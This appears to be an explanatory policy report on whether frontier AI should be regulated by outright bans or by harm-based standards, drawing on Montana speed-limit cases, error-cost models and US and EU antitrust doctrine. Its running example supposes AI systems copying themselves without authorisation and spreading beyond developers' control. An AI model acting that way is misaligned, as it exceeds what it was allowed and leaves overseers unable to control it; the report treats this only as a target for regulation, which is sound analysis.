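# Banning Conduct Outright or Requiring Proof of Harm: Two Ways to Regulate Advanced AI

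## What each kind of rule makes the enforcer prove

A government can regulate a dangerous activity in two ways. An outright ban, or bright-line prohibition, forbids a specific act whether or not it harms anyone. A harm-based standard leaves the act lawful and penalises only people who caused harm or created more risk than the law allows. Most legal systems use both. A driver must keep to the speed limit, and may also have to pay for damage done while driving below it.

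Legislators now face this choice over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), especially over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. For example, a legislature could forbid developers to let an AI system replicate autonomously, which means making a working copy of itself without human authorisation. It could instead hold a developer responsible only if a copy went on to cause harm, such as by disabling a hospital's computers. Or it could punish only a developer who intended that harm or knew it would happen. The enforcer, who may be a prosecutor, a regulator or a private person suing for compensation, would have to prove different facts under each rule.

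### The parts of a prohibition

Lawyers call each fact on such a list an element. The main elements are the actor, the act, the result, the causal link between act and result, and the actor's state of mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024), a guide for members of the US Congress, divides criminal statutes into much the same parts.

Some statutes cover "whoever" commits the prohibited act. Others cover only certain people. The federal duty to report child abuse, for example, binds doctors, teachers and members of other listed professions. In AI law, the definition of a frontier developer determines who is covered, usually through a threshold of computing power, revenue or both. A company below the threshold isn't bound by the prohibitions that apply to its larger rivals.

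The act is normally something a person does, but it can also be a failure to do something the law requires. US courts also accept possession, although possessing something is, strictly, neither acting nor failing to act. This matters for AI because a legislature may want to forbid making or holding a system that could do something dangerous (a capability ban), not just doing the dangerous thing (a conduct ban). Capability bans are still rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists 127 AI prohibitions, most of them in areas such as manipulation and children's safety, where older law already forbids the underlying conduct. Capability bans have no such precedent in domestic AI law, and a handful of the twenty jurisdictions account for most of them.

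Circumstances can be elements too. If a town forbids jaywalking at two in the afternoon, the prosecutor must prove the time as well as the crossing. Similarly, if a ban on replication included the words "without authorisation", the enforcer would have to prove that the system copied itself and that nobody had given permission.

When a rule requires a harmful result, the enforcer has more to prove. One federal hacking offence applies only where the defendant's actions damage a computer, and drug dealers face heavier penalties if a death results from the crime. The prosecutor has to prove the damage or death, and then prove that the defendant's conduct caused it. With AI, causation may be harder to prove than the harm, since a user, an attacker or another company's software may stand between the developer and the victim.

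The law grades states of mind, and the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates four grades with a drinking glass in a rooftop restaurant. A patron who throws the glass at a rival fan below, hoping to hit him, acts purposefully. One who drops it into a crowd, practically certain that it will hit somebody but not caring whom, acts knowingly. One who stands it on the ledge, aware of a substantial risk that it will fall on someone, acts recklessly. One who puts it there without noticing a risk that any reasonable person would have noticed acts negligently. The last two patrons do the same thing, so the enforcer needs evidence of what each was thinking to tell them apart. For a company, that usually means its internal records.

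Under an outright ban, the enforcer must prove only who acted and what they did. In the replication example, the regulator proves that the law covers the company and that its system copied itself without permission. A harm-based standard also requires proof of harm and its cause, here that the hospital's computers failed because of the copy. If the law requires only risk, the enforcer proves the level of risk instead. An intent requirement adds proof of what the company meant or knew. A law can require intent without requiring harm. Attempted assault, for example, is a crime even if the attacker misses and injures no one.

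### How Montana came to have a speed limit

Montana's speed law in the late 1990s shows the difference plainly. In December 1995, after Congress repealed the federal speed limit, Montana became the only US state with no daytime limit for motorists, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Montana Drivers Regain Right to Floor It From Dawn to Dusk*. Drivers still had to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions" (Montana Code Annotated, *Speed restrictions*, 1997), a test people remember as "reasonable and prudent". Numerical limits applied only at night and in towns.

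In March 1996 a Montana highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles on a dry, almost empty road, clocked it at a steady 85 miles per hour and gave him a ticket. The officer thought 85 was unsafe there but did not say what speed would have been safe. The state's highest court later asked the attorney general how fast a driver with a sound car could go on a clear day in light traffic and be sure of obeying the law. He said that it would depend and that he had no number to give. About 190 officers were then patrolling the roads, each using their own judgement.

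In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the speed clause was void for vagueness. Under that doctrine, a criminal law must let ordinary people understand what it forbids and give the police at least minimal guidelines to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Montana's statute required drivers to consider traffic, brakes, the vehicle's weight, the slope, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead, but did not specify how much each should count.

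Chief Justice Turnage, dissenting, pointed out that the statute dated from 1955 and that other drivers had apparently understood it for 43 years. Justice Regnier, also dissenting and joined by Justice Gray, described the road as narrow, hilly and buckled by frost, with farm vehicles liable to appear, and thought 85 plainly unreasonable there. The majority had noted that the day was clear and that there was no significant traffic. The seven judges' disagreement over whether the speed was obviously too high lends some support to the majority's case.

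A day later the court rejected a second appeal by the same driver. Two officers had caught Stanko at 117 and 121 miles per hour as he came over the crests of hills, and juries can convict for reckless driving on proof of "willful or wanton disregard" for safety. Stanko objected that nobody had been injured. The Montana Supreme Court's second *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) held that the statute did not require an injury, and it approved the trial judge's refusal of a jury instruction that would in effect have made serious injury an element of the offense. The state still had to prove disregard for other people's safety, and it relied on the narrow road and the blind crest as well as Stanko's speed.

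Terry Trieweiler, who wrote the opinion in the 85-mile-per-hour case, later told Montana Public Radio, in *'I can't drive 55.' Why Montana's speed limits keep increasing* (2023), that the legislature could set a speed limit but the police could not set one car by car. The legislature had rejected a limit in 1997, but it then passed one that took effect on Memorial Day 1999. According to CBS News' *Montana OKs A Speed Limit*, the new limits were 75 miles per hour on interstate highways, and 70 by day and 65 by night on most two-lane roads. To prove a violation, an officer now had to identify the driver and produce a radar reading.

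The cap deals with the clear cases, but Montana kept its old test for conditions such as ice and fog. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1999), drivers below the cap still had a duty to go no faster than is "reasonable and prudent". The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 149* (1999), as its sponsor introduced it, said that a driver below the cap could still be going too fast for the conditions, and that a driver above it could not use good conditions as a defense.

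The Stanko ruling rested on Montana's constitution and concerned a criminal penalty, so it does not settle whether vague laws in general are valid. Civil courts routinely apply the equally open phrase "reasonable care" in accident cases. But the attorney general's difficulty in Stanko does carry over to AI. An official who cannot say beforehand what the law allows will have trouble persuading a court that a company should have known it.

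### Precision, timing and trigger

Neither version of Montana's speed law required proof of a crash. The 1999 change let drivers learn the limit before they set out. Debates about AI law often confuse this kind of change with two others.

In *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide afterwards which ones qualify. Kaplow treats precision as a separate question, although rules are often precise and standards vague, as everyday usage suggests. A tax code, which is fixed in advance, draws far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked to set a fair tax. Wording alone does not determine whether a law functions as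 a rule or a standard either, because a vague prohibition works almost like a list if everyone knows that courts will follow a particular government study of dangerous chemicals.

Steven Shavell, another legal economist, distinguishes in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) between officials stepping in before an act, after the act, and after harm. A regulator can refuse to let a nuclear plant operate. It can fine a hotel that has no sprinklers, even if there has been no fire. Or the law can make the hotel pay only after a fire. Shavell's timing is separate from Kaplow's, though both are about before and after. An agency may refuse a licence in advance under a test as loose as "unsafe", and a court may punish a breach of an exact rule years later.

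Whether conduct or harm triggers a law is separate from how precise the law is. A law that applied only when an AI system had caused more than 50 deaths would be precise, but it would depend entirely on harm. A law against "manipulative techniques" could apply to conduct that hurt nobody, and a developer might have little idea what it covered. Someone who wants certainty for developers therefore does not have to favour bans, which may not provide it.

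Some AI duties fit neither pattern neatly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes most of the relevant duties in the European Union's AI Act as obligations of care, under which a company must have monitoring in place but does not guarantee that it will avoid harm. The enforcer must prove that the company failed to do what the duty required, but not that anyone was harmed. The activity itself remains lawful.

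### From a flat ban to proof of intent

Several intermediate forms lie between an outright ban and a full intent requirement, and traffic law has examples of these too. California Vehicle Code section 22351 creates a rebuttable presumption that a driver who exceeds certain posted limits has broken the law. The state has to prove only the speed, as a Montana officer does with a radar gun, and the driver can then rebut the presumption by proving that the speed was safe in the conditions.

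Germany's Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's holder strictly liable for harm. If a car in operation kills or injures someone or damages property, the holder must pay compensation, however careful he or she has been, unless the cause was force majeure, meaning an overwhelming outside event. The driver, by contrast, is not liable if the damage was not the driver's fault.

| Form of rule | What the enforcer must prove | Example from the road |
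|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Actor and act | Driving at 90 where the limit is 70 |
| Rebuttable presumption | Actor and act; the defendant must then prove that the act was safe | Exceeding a presumptive limit in California |
| Strict liability | Actor, activity, harm and causal link, but no fault | A German holder whose car injures a pedestrian |
| Negligence | Actor, act, harm, causal link and a lack of reasonable care | A driver who injures a cyclist after failing to look |
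| Intent requirement | Actor, act, and purpose or knowledge; harm as well under some statutes | Driving at a person in order to hit them |

The table runs roughly from the fewest elements to prove to the most, which is not quite the order of difficulty. Recklessness belongs between negligence and intent, yet Montana convicted Stanko of it without a victim, when a German court applying strict liability would have had no harm to rule on. Criminal lawyers also use "strict liability" for offences that require no guilty state of mind, even where no harm has occurred, and an ordinary speeding offence can qualify.

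Advanced AI is hard to place in this table. Some of the harms people fear, such as a system spreading beyond its developer's reach, might be impossible to undo, and a law that required proof of them would come too late. But a ban depends on somebody knowing beforehand which acts are dangerous. Shavell observes that when the state knows less about a danger than the people creating it, there is a case for waiting, because harm provides evidence of what is dangerous. How far that holds when mistakes are very serious depends on how bad it would be to err in each direction. Montana's judges could point to highway engineers who calculate sight and stopping distances for particular roads. For most of the AI capabilities that worry legislators, nobody can yet make a comparable calculation, and the result would go out of date quickly. Montana's interstate limit was 75 miles per hour in 1999 and 80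 in the Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023). The abilities of AI systems can change a good deal within months, so a threshold drawn around this year's most dangerous models may soon cover ordinary ones.

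## How the costs of error decide between a ban and case-by-case judgment

Montana's legislature had to set the speed limit of 75 miles per hour only once, and the police could then apply it to every driver on an interstate highway. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gives the economic reason why a rule suits speeding. Rules typically cost more to write than standards, because someone must work out beforehand what the law should forbid. Standards cost more to use, because people must predict how a court will interpret them and the court must decide what they require in each case. A rule is therefore most worthwhile where the same conduct recurs often, since the cost of writing it is spread over many cases.

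The legal scholar Eric Posner gives the simplest version of the comparison in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*. The legislature weighs the one-time cost of writing a rule against the cost of judging each case under a standard, multiplied by the expected number of cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that researching a rule costs $10 million and that each case costs $200,000 more to decide under a standard. The rule pays for itself after 50 cases. Speeding would produce 50 cases very quickly, while an act that happens twice a decade would take 250 years.

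Rules can also prevent harm that standards do not, because they are easier to look up. If people learn what a rule requires but not what a standard requires, only the rule will change how they behave.

This seems to favour standards for advanced AI. Few companies build the most capable models, and much of what they do is new. A legislature might pay for research into a danger that never arises, and might have to pay again every year or so as its thresholds go out of date. Large developers already employ lawyers, so they need the clarity of a rule less than a motorist does.

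However, Kaplow's comparison depends on the number of acts, not the number of firms. Five companies might train only a few very large models a year between them, but their AI agents could start copies of themselves thousands of times a day, so the argument for a rule is stronger for copying than for training. Courts can derive a rule from a run of similar decisions, as Posner notes, which makes a standard clearer over time, but a handful of companies may not produce enough lawsuits for that. And where a single case could involve enormous damage, deciding it correctly matters much more than saving on drafting costs.

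### Counting mistakes in both directions

An enforcer can mistakenly stop a harmless act (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). The usual way of weighing these mistakes comes from antitrust, the law that protects competition, and from Frank Easterbrook's 1984 article *The Limits of Antitrust*, which drew attention to their relative costs. According to the passage quoted in Truth on the Market's *'The Limits of Antitrust' by Frank Easterbrook*, the law should minimise the total cost of harmful practices that escape, useful practices that it condemns or deters, and the legal system itself.

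Easterbrook used this accounting to argue for restraint. Manne and Wright (2009), in *The Limits of Antitrust in the New Economy*, identify his premise that false negatives tend to correct themselves, because a monopoly that charges too much attracts rivals, while false positives persist, because a mistaken precedent stays in force. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, considers the method neutral but objects that opponents of antitrust enforcement overstate how common and serious false positives are, and understate false negatives.

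Easterbrook's premise that mistakes of leniency correct themselves would need separate evidence in the case of AI. Rivals have a reason to undercut a company that overcharges, but no similar reason to track down an AI system that has copied itself beyond its developer's control. A legislator can still compare the costs of error as Easterbrook does without accepting that premise.

Katsoulacos and Ulph (2008) modeled these error costs formally in *On Optimal Legal Standards for Competition Policy*. They wrote about competition authorities but note that environmental and tax agencies face the same problem. In their model, an agency regulates a class of acts, some harmful and some not, and cannot tell directly which are which. It can ban them all, permit them all, or review each one with an imperfect test and stop those that the test flags.

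Let g be the share of acts that are harmful, H the harm each one does, and B the benefit of each harmless act. Let R be the chance that review catches a harmful act, and G the chance that it clears a harmless one. The loss is the shortfall from a perfect regulator, who would stop every harmful act and no others. Katsoulacos and Ulph illustrate the model with g = 0.1, R = 0.9 and G = 0.8. If B = 1, these values give the right-hand column below.

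| Policy | Expected loss per act | Loss per 100 acts in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | (1 − g)B | 90 |
| Permission | gH | 10H |
| Case-by-case review | g(1 − R)H + (1 − g)(1 − G)B | H + 18 |

Suppose the 100 acts are requests by developers to let an AI system copy itself onto new servers. Ten of the copies would do harm and 90 would not. Review catches nine of the ten, but it also flags 18 of the 90. Two-thirds of the flagged requests are therefore harmless, even though review is right at least 80% of the time about either kind, because harmless requests are so much more common.

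Whether the agency should act on its own test depends on H. Refusing all 27 flagged requests prevents nine harms and gives up 18 benefits, so it is worthwhile only if each harm is more than twice as large as each benefit. If H is below 2, the agency should permit every request. Of the 73 requests the test clears, 72 are harmless and one is harmful. If H is above 72, that one harm outweighs the 72 benefits, and the agency should refuse the cleared requests too, which amounts to a ban. Case-by-case review does best when H is between 2 and 72. Katsoulacos and Ulph give the lower cut-off; the upper one and the variations that follow are this report's calculations from the model.

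If H is 20 and B is 1, for example, the loss per 100 acts is 90 under a ban, 200 under permission and 38 under review. If one act in 100 is harmful instead of one in ten, the H/B cut-off rises to 22 for choosing review over permission and to 792 for choosing a ban over review, because preventing each harm means blocking many more harmless acts. In general, review is better than permission when H/B is above (1 − g)(1 − G) ÷ gR, and a ban is better than review when H/B is above (1 − g)G ÷ g(1 − R), where g is the share of acts that are harmful, R is the share of harmful acts that review stops and G is the share of harmless acts that it allows.

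### When review is slow, costly or inaccurate

The range of 2 to 72 is based on the assumptions that review is free and immediate and that a ban stops only the acts it names. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time changes the range considerably.

| Change to the example | Review is cheapest when H is between |
|---|---|
| None | 2 and 72 |
| R and G both fall to 0.7 | 3.9 and 21 |
| Each review costs 0.2 | 4.2 and 52 |
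| A quarter of the harm or benefit occurs before a decision | 2 and 24 |
| The ban also frightens firms out of 45 harmless acts it does not cover | 2 and 117 |

A less accurate test narrows the range from both ends. If R and G add up to 1, the test is no better than a random draw and the range disappears. The agency then has to choose between a ban and permission, depending on whether H is above 9.

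Raising R from 0.9 to 0.95 halves the number of harmful acts missed and doubles the upper cut-off, to 144. Raising G from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the upper cut-off only to 81, but halves the lower one. So legislators who fear a very serious harm and want to avoid a ban gain more from tests that miss fewer dangerous systems than from tests that clear more safe ones.

A higher cost makes review less attractive at every level of harm. In the example, once a review costs more than 0.63, or about two-thirds of the benefit of a harmless act, another policy always costs less.

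Delay mainly strengthens the case for a ban. If acts go ahead while the agency investigates, the harmful ones will do some damage before the agency stops them. The agency could instead make developers wait for approval, but waiting would reduce the benefit of harmless acts. If it reduced that benefit by a quarter, review would cause the smallest losses between 4 and 54. Katsoulacos and Ulph model only investigations that follow the act and leave prior approval to later work.

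The last row of the table accounts for useful work that a ban deters. Developers who cannot tell exactly where a prohibition ends may give up harmless projects just outside it. This raises the ban's loss from 90 to 135 per 100 acts, so case-by-case review remains the better choice up to a much higher level of harm.

Review also deters firms from acting. Katsoulacos and Ulph assume that firms don't know whether their own acts are harmful, so the fear of being stopped discourages harmful and harmless acts in equal proportion. At H = 2.1, just above the lower cut-off, review beats permission by 0.9 per 100 acts, while the 100 acts together are worth 69 to society. If fear of an investigation stopped even two firms in every 100 from acting, society would lose more than it gained from better decisions. Katsoulacos and Ulph conclude that a test only just good enough to act on does worse than a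 blanket policy. Where the acts as a group do more harm than good, the same reasoning favours a ban, because a ban discourages more of them than review does.

That assumption is doubtful for some AI risks. A developer that has tested its own system may know far more about the danger than a regulator does. If companies with dangerous systems expect to fail review and those with safe systems expect to pass, review will mostly deter the companies with dangerous systems, and the model understates the value of review.

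### What a small budget does to a standard

An agency also has to be able to afford its reviews. *The Hidden Rules of a Modest Antitrust* (Woodcock, 2021) argues that US courts overlooked this when they replaced many antitrust prohibitions with case-by-case inquiry into harm. Permitting a practice costs an agency almost nothing. To enforce a ban, the agency must find the practice and bring a case, and under a case-by-case standard it must also establish which instances are harmful. A court can save the agency money by replacing another case-by-case standard with a ban, but the agency can save money only by bringing fewer cases. Any conduct it does not examine becomes legal in practice, even though no legislature or court has decided that it should be.

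Suppose again that H is 20, so that reviewing every act loses 38 per 100, banning them all loses 90, and permitting them all loses 200. If an agency can review only 20 of every 100 acts and lets the other 80 go ahead, the loss is about 168, much worse than under a ban. The agency would have to review about 68 of every 100 acts before the standard did better than a ban. These figures ignore deterrence, and a small chance of a very large fine might lead many firms to be careful.

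Woodcock argues that if the acts an agency cannot afford to examine are mostly good, the agency should permit them, and if they are mostly bad, the law should forbid them. The mistake is to let the budget determine the choice without anyone noticing. In an earlier abstract, for *Per Se in Itself*, Woodcock adds that bans in some areas free resources for more careful review in others. A regulator might therefore use a few simple bans to free resources for detailed study of the hardest cases.

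Shifting the burden of proof would help less than it seems. A rebuttable presumption like California's makes cases cheaper to win, but an agency that expects to lose whenever the act was safe still has to work out which cases are worth bringing. Woodcock argues that this search is a large part of the expense.

The historical evidence fits the argument. By 2015, the combined antitrust budget of the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had fallen, as a share of the economy, to about a seventh of its 1942 peak. The Justice Department opened 20 monopolisation investigations in 1972 and filed 13 cases. In the five years to 2019, it averaged two investigations a year and filed no cases. But Congress had cut the budgets partly because it had come to think much of the conduct was harmless, so enforcement might have declined under the old prohibitions too.

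An AI regulator with a modest staff could closely watch a handful of frontier developers. It would struggle if the law also covered what their systems do once customers are using them, because a budget large enough to review ten new models a year would not be enough to review millions of agents.

### What a regulator can learn by waiting

The discussion so far has treated the test's accuracy as fixed, but one advantage of a standard is that regulators can learn from what firms do before deciding exactly what to require. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that knows how much a precaution would benefit the public but not what it would cost each firm. Its example is a requirement that banks hold more capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The regulator must set one level for every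 bank.

In a numerical example, the precaution brings a public benefit of 0.5 and costs 0.1 for some banks and 1 for others. Nobody knows what share of banks has the low cost, and every share is equally likely. A regulator that must set a rule in advance will compare the benefit with the average cost of 0.55 and require nothing. Under a standard, the banks act before the regulator decides. Those with low costs take the precaution, partly because each guesses that other banks also have low costs and that the requirement will be strict. Those with high costs don't take it. The regulator then counts how many banks have taken the precaution and makes it compulsory only if enough have.

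Some banks guess wrong and have to change course, which costs them 0.05 each. The standard still produces an average gain of 0.076 per bank, compared with nothing under the rule. The gain falls to 0.046 if the regulator starts with a better idea of the share of low-cost banks. Standards are therefore worth more when the regulator is more uncertain, as long as changing course is cheap.

This depends on there being many banks, each too small to affect the outcome. A single large firm knows that the regulator is drawing conclusions from its behaviour, and can hide what the precaution would cost. If changing course is expensive, the firm can skip the precaution, confident that the regulator will not demand a change that costs more than it is worth. A rule set in advance prevents this. But when changing course is only moderately expensive, a standard can still work better than a rule for a single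 firm.

Frontier AI is closer to the case of a few large firms. Retraining a finished model can be expensive, and a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall every copy. A developer could therefore make a choice that the regulator cannot easily undo. Kotowski and colleagues suggest combining a rule that first prohibits the lowest level of care with a standard that later determines how much more to require. For AI, the regulator might make security for model weights compulsory from the start, then require further precautions once it had seen what developers could manage.

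In this model, the regulator learns the cost of care. The model takes the benefit as known, though Kotowski and colleagues concede that estimating it may be very difficult in practice. For AI, the benefit depends on how dangerous the systems are, which is the main thing legislators don't know. A regulator could see that every developer can afford a precaution and still not know whether it was needed.

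### Guessing at the numbers

Ignorance of this kind is the most obvious objection to the approach. Posner notes that just to apply Kaplow's comparison, a legislature would need to know the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, and the probability of accidents under each, among other things. It could commission studies, but first deciding whether they were worth their cost would require another calculation of the same sort, and so on without end. A legislature that had learned enough to choose confidently between a rule and a standard might also have learned enough to write the rule. Posner observes that legislatures and courts do little of this analysis in practice and mostly imitate earlier law.

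Posner accepts that a model can help identify what matters even when nobody can measure it precisely. Rough ranges are sometimes enough. If H is 20 and the tests are as accurate as in the example, review is the best policy under the model whenever the harmful share is between about 1% and 29%, so two legislators could disagree widely about the risk and still support the same law. But if one thinks H is 5 and the other thinks it is 5,000, the model can only help them see why they disagree. The accuracy of the tests is also uncertain, because nobody can count how many dangerous systems a test misses when the danger has not yet appeared.

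A different problem is that, unless review is perfect, a large enough H justifies a ban however rare the harm. Suppose one act in a million is harmful, each harmless act is worth $1 million, and review is as accurate as before. A ban becomes the cheapest policy once H exceeds about $8 trillion. Anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster and insists its probability is not zero can use the formula to justify banning almost anything. Critics of precautionary regulation have long made a similar complaint.

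Supporters of bans can reply that some harms really are that large, and that leaving them out would also be a mistake. But then benefits have to be treated the same way. An AI system that might cause a catastrophe might also help prevent one, so B could be enormous too. If neither number has a limit, the model gives no answer. To get one, a legislator has to put finite values on both and ask for evidence about g, instead of accepting any probability above zero.

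The case for a ban when H is very high also assumes that people obey it. Suppose that in the original example developers would hide one in ten harmful acts under a ban but submit all of them for review. The ban would then miss as many harmful acts as review does and stop five times as many harmless ones, so it would be the worse policy no matter how large H was.

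## How antitrust decides what is illegal without proof of effects

For more than a century, American antitrust courts have chosen between bans and case-by-case judgment without reliable figures for how much harm their errors cause. They rely on experience instead. Once judges have seen a practice often enough to predict that it will nearly always harm competition, they treat it as illegal per se, which means they don't examine its actual effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

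Neither category appears in the statute. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids "every" contract in restraint of trade. Taken literally, that would outlaw most commerce, because any contract restrains the people who sign it. In *Standard Oil* (1911), the Supreme Court read the Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints, but suggested that some agreements were so plainly harmful that courts could condemn them at once. *The Future Adaptation of the Per Se Rule of Illegality* (Kovacic, 2021) traces how judges have since added practices to the per se category and removed them.

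### Four cases that shaped the per se rule

The defendants in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) were oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline in the Midwest to keep its price from falling. The Supreme Court held that any combination formed to raise, lower or stabilise a price is illegal per se. It added in a footnote that the government did not have to prove that the companies had the power to fix prices. As Kovacic reads it, the violation is complete as soon as the companies agree. The prosecutor has to prove the agreement and its subject, but not a result or a causal link. Seven years earlier, during the Depression, the Court had let a group of coal producers sell through a common agent that set their prices.

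*Northern Pacific* (1958) concerned a railway that sold and leased land on condition that buyers and tenants ship their goods on its trains. The Supreme Court praised per se rules for giving businesses certainty and for sparing courts an "incredibly complicated and prolonged economic investigation" into whole industries. By the early 1970s, the Court had extended per se rules to agreements to divide territories, some boycotts and many of the restrictions manufacturers place on dealers.

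Kovacic attributes much of this growth to the justices' belief that the rule of reason was so burdensome that plaintiffs could not win under it, which would make any conduct left to it legal in practice. Because they saw a choice between banning ambiguous conduct and effectively allowing it, they banned a good deal of it. The court later abandoned some of those bans. In 1967 it ruled that limiting where dealers could resell a manufacturer's goods was illegal per se for the manufacturer, and ten years later it reversed itself.

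*BMI v. CBS* (1979) made the per se rule harder to apply. Thousands of composers had pooled their songs and offered broadcasters a blanket licence to play any of them for a single fee. They had literally agreed on a price, but the Supreme Court refused to condemn the licence for that reason alone. It said courts must first ask whether a practice looks like one that would "always or almost always" restrict competition and reduce output, and whether efficiency plausibly justifies it. Since then, according to the legal scholar Daniel Crane, whom Kovacic quotes, "price fixing" has been a conclusion that courts reach after some analysis. A plaintiff may therefore have to argue briefly about a practice's likely effects before a court will apply the per se rule.

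In 1911 the Supreme Court banned agreements between manufacturers and retailers on minimum resale prices, and the ban lasted until *Leegin* (2007) moved these agreements to the rule of reason. Critics had argued that many such agreements were useful, for example because they let shops pay for advice and service without losing customers to discounters. Before *Leegin*, the court had already weakened the ban indirectly. In 1919 it ruled that a manufacturer that simply announced its prices and cut off discounters had made no agreement, and in the 1980s it required stronger proof of an agreement. Justice Lewis Powell's papers show that in 1983 he considered asking the court to abolish the ban, but feared that Congress would respond by writing it into the statute.

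Under the indirect approach, the court's stricter definition of an agreement also applied to cartels, which nearly everyone thinks the law should ban. Kovacic considers this a serious distortion. The economics is also unsettled. Some recent studies find that minimum resale prices can help competitors collude, which was one of the original reasons for suspicion of them.

A ban can be a good rule without being right every time. As Kovacic says, a rule that makes drivers stop at red lights is still good even if one driver in a hundred could safely have gone through. In *Maricopa* (1982), a case about doctors' fees, the Supreme Court openly accepted that its per se rules would strike down some agreements that a full inquiry might have found reasonable.

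### What a plaintiff must prove under the rule of reason

A rule-of-reason case proceeds in steps, and the burden of proof moves between the parties:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement has substantially harmed competition or probably will. Higher prices or lower output can be direct evidence. Otherwise the plaintiff usually has to define the market and show that the defendants have power in it, which is often the most expensive part of the case.
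2. The defendant shows that the agreement benefits competition, perhaps by lowering costs or making a new product possible.
3. The plaintiff shows that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit.
4. If the case is still undecided, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

Courts weigh harm against benefit in few rule-of-reason cases. Michael Carrier, a law professor, examined 222 rule-of-reason decisions from 1999 to 2009 in *The Rule of Reason: An Empirical Update for the 21st Century* (2009). Courts ended 97% of them at the first step because the plaintiff had not shown harm to competition. They reached the weighing step in about 2%.

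These figures support the justices' old suspicion that conduct judged under the rule of reason is close to legal. But they exclude cases that settled, and a defendant who expects to lose has good reason to settle. They also exclude the plainest violations, which fall under the per se rule. The 97% figure therefore shows how hard the first step is for plaintiffs whose cases reach a decision, but not how many harmful agreements escape liability.

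Since the 1980s the Supreme Court has also allowed a shorter inquiry, called the "quick look". In 1984 it struck down limits that the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) had placed on televised college football. The court did not apply the per se rule, because sports teams have to agree on some things to play each other at all. But it found the harm obvious enough to condemn the limits without a detailed study of the market. Two years later it used the same approach to condemn an agreement among dentists not to send X-rays to insurers. In *California Dental* (1999) it said that the three methods have no sharp boundaries and that the depth of an inquiry should suit the case.

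| Method | What the plaintiff must prove | What the defendant can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Per se rule | An agreement of a forbidden kind | That the agreement is of a different kind |
| Quick look | An agreement whose harm is obvious from its terms | That it has a plausible benefit to competition |
| Rule of reason | An agreement, and actual or likely harm to competition | That it did no harm, or that its benefits outweigh the harm |

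### When competitors exchange data

Exchanging information is hard to classify because it can help or harm competition. A company that knows what its rivals charge may cut its prices to win their customers. But knowing rivals' prices also makes collusion easier, because each cartel member can check that the others are keeping to the agreed price.

In *United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that exchanging price data is not illegal per se, because it can make markets more competitive. American courts look mainly at the industry's structure and the type of information exchanged. They apply the rule of reason even to an exchange of future prices. Khoo and Soh (2020), in *The Inefficiency of Quasi-Per Se Rules*, think such an exchange would probably fail that test.

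For years US agencies also offered a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which they would not normally object to companies exchanging data. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, a 2026 submission by a technology think tank, a third party had to manage the exchange and the data had to be more than three months old. Each statistic had to draw on at least five companies, with none contributing more than a quarter of it. These conditions were as precise as a ban, but they set out what companies could do. The Justice Department withdrew the policy in 2023.

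European Union law is stricter. It forbids agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and it treats some exchanges of information as restrictions by object, so the authority does not have to prove any effect. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting between mobile operators could be enough. Companies can still seek an exemption, but they must prove that the agreement brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restrictions are indispensable and that competition survives. This resembles California's rebuttable presumption about speeding, which is why Khoo and Soh call it a "quasi-per se" rule.

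Khoo and Soh prefer the American approach. They describe liability for exchanging information as preventive, because it applies whether or not the companies go on to collude. A preventive rule will inevitably prohibit some harmless exchanges, and they argue that the harm from mistakes under the EU's version outweighs what it saves in enforcement. Their argument draws on economic theory and treats efficiency as the goal. European law has also treated competition as valuable in itself, and someone who shares that view would worry less about forbidding a useful exchange. More countries have copied the European model. Research that Khoo and Soh cite found that by 2010, 51% of countries had competition laws resembling the EU's and 10% had laws resembling those of the United States.

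### Software that recommends rents

Pricing software raises the same question even when competitors never meet. RealPage sells landlords software that recommends apartment rents. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the complaint alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data on leases, renewals and occupancy, and that RealPage used the data to recommend rents to their competitors. The complaint also alleged that the software had "guardrails" that overrode its own model in ways that tended to push rents up.

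Tenants had begun suing in late 2022, and a federal court in Tennessee took up their combined cases. In 2023 the judge declined to apply the per se rule but allowed the main claims to continue under the rule of reason. One reason, ITIF reports, was that landlords departed from the recommended rents as much as 10 to 20% of the time. But in December 2024 a judge in Washington state found that tenants suing Yardi, another supplier of rent software, had plausibly alleged a per se violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yardi Systems Loses Bid to Toss Algorithm Price-Fixing Suit* (2024).

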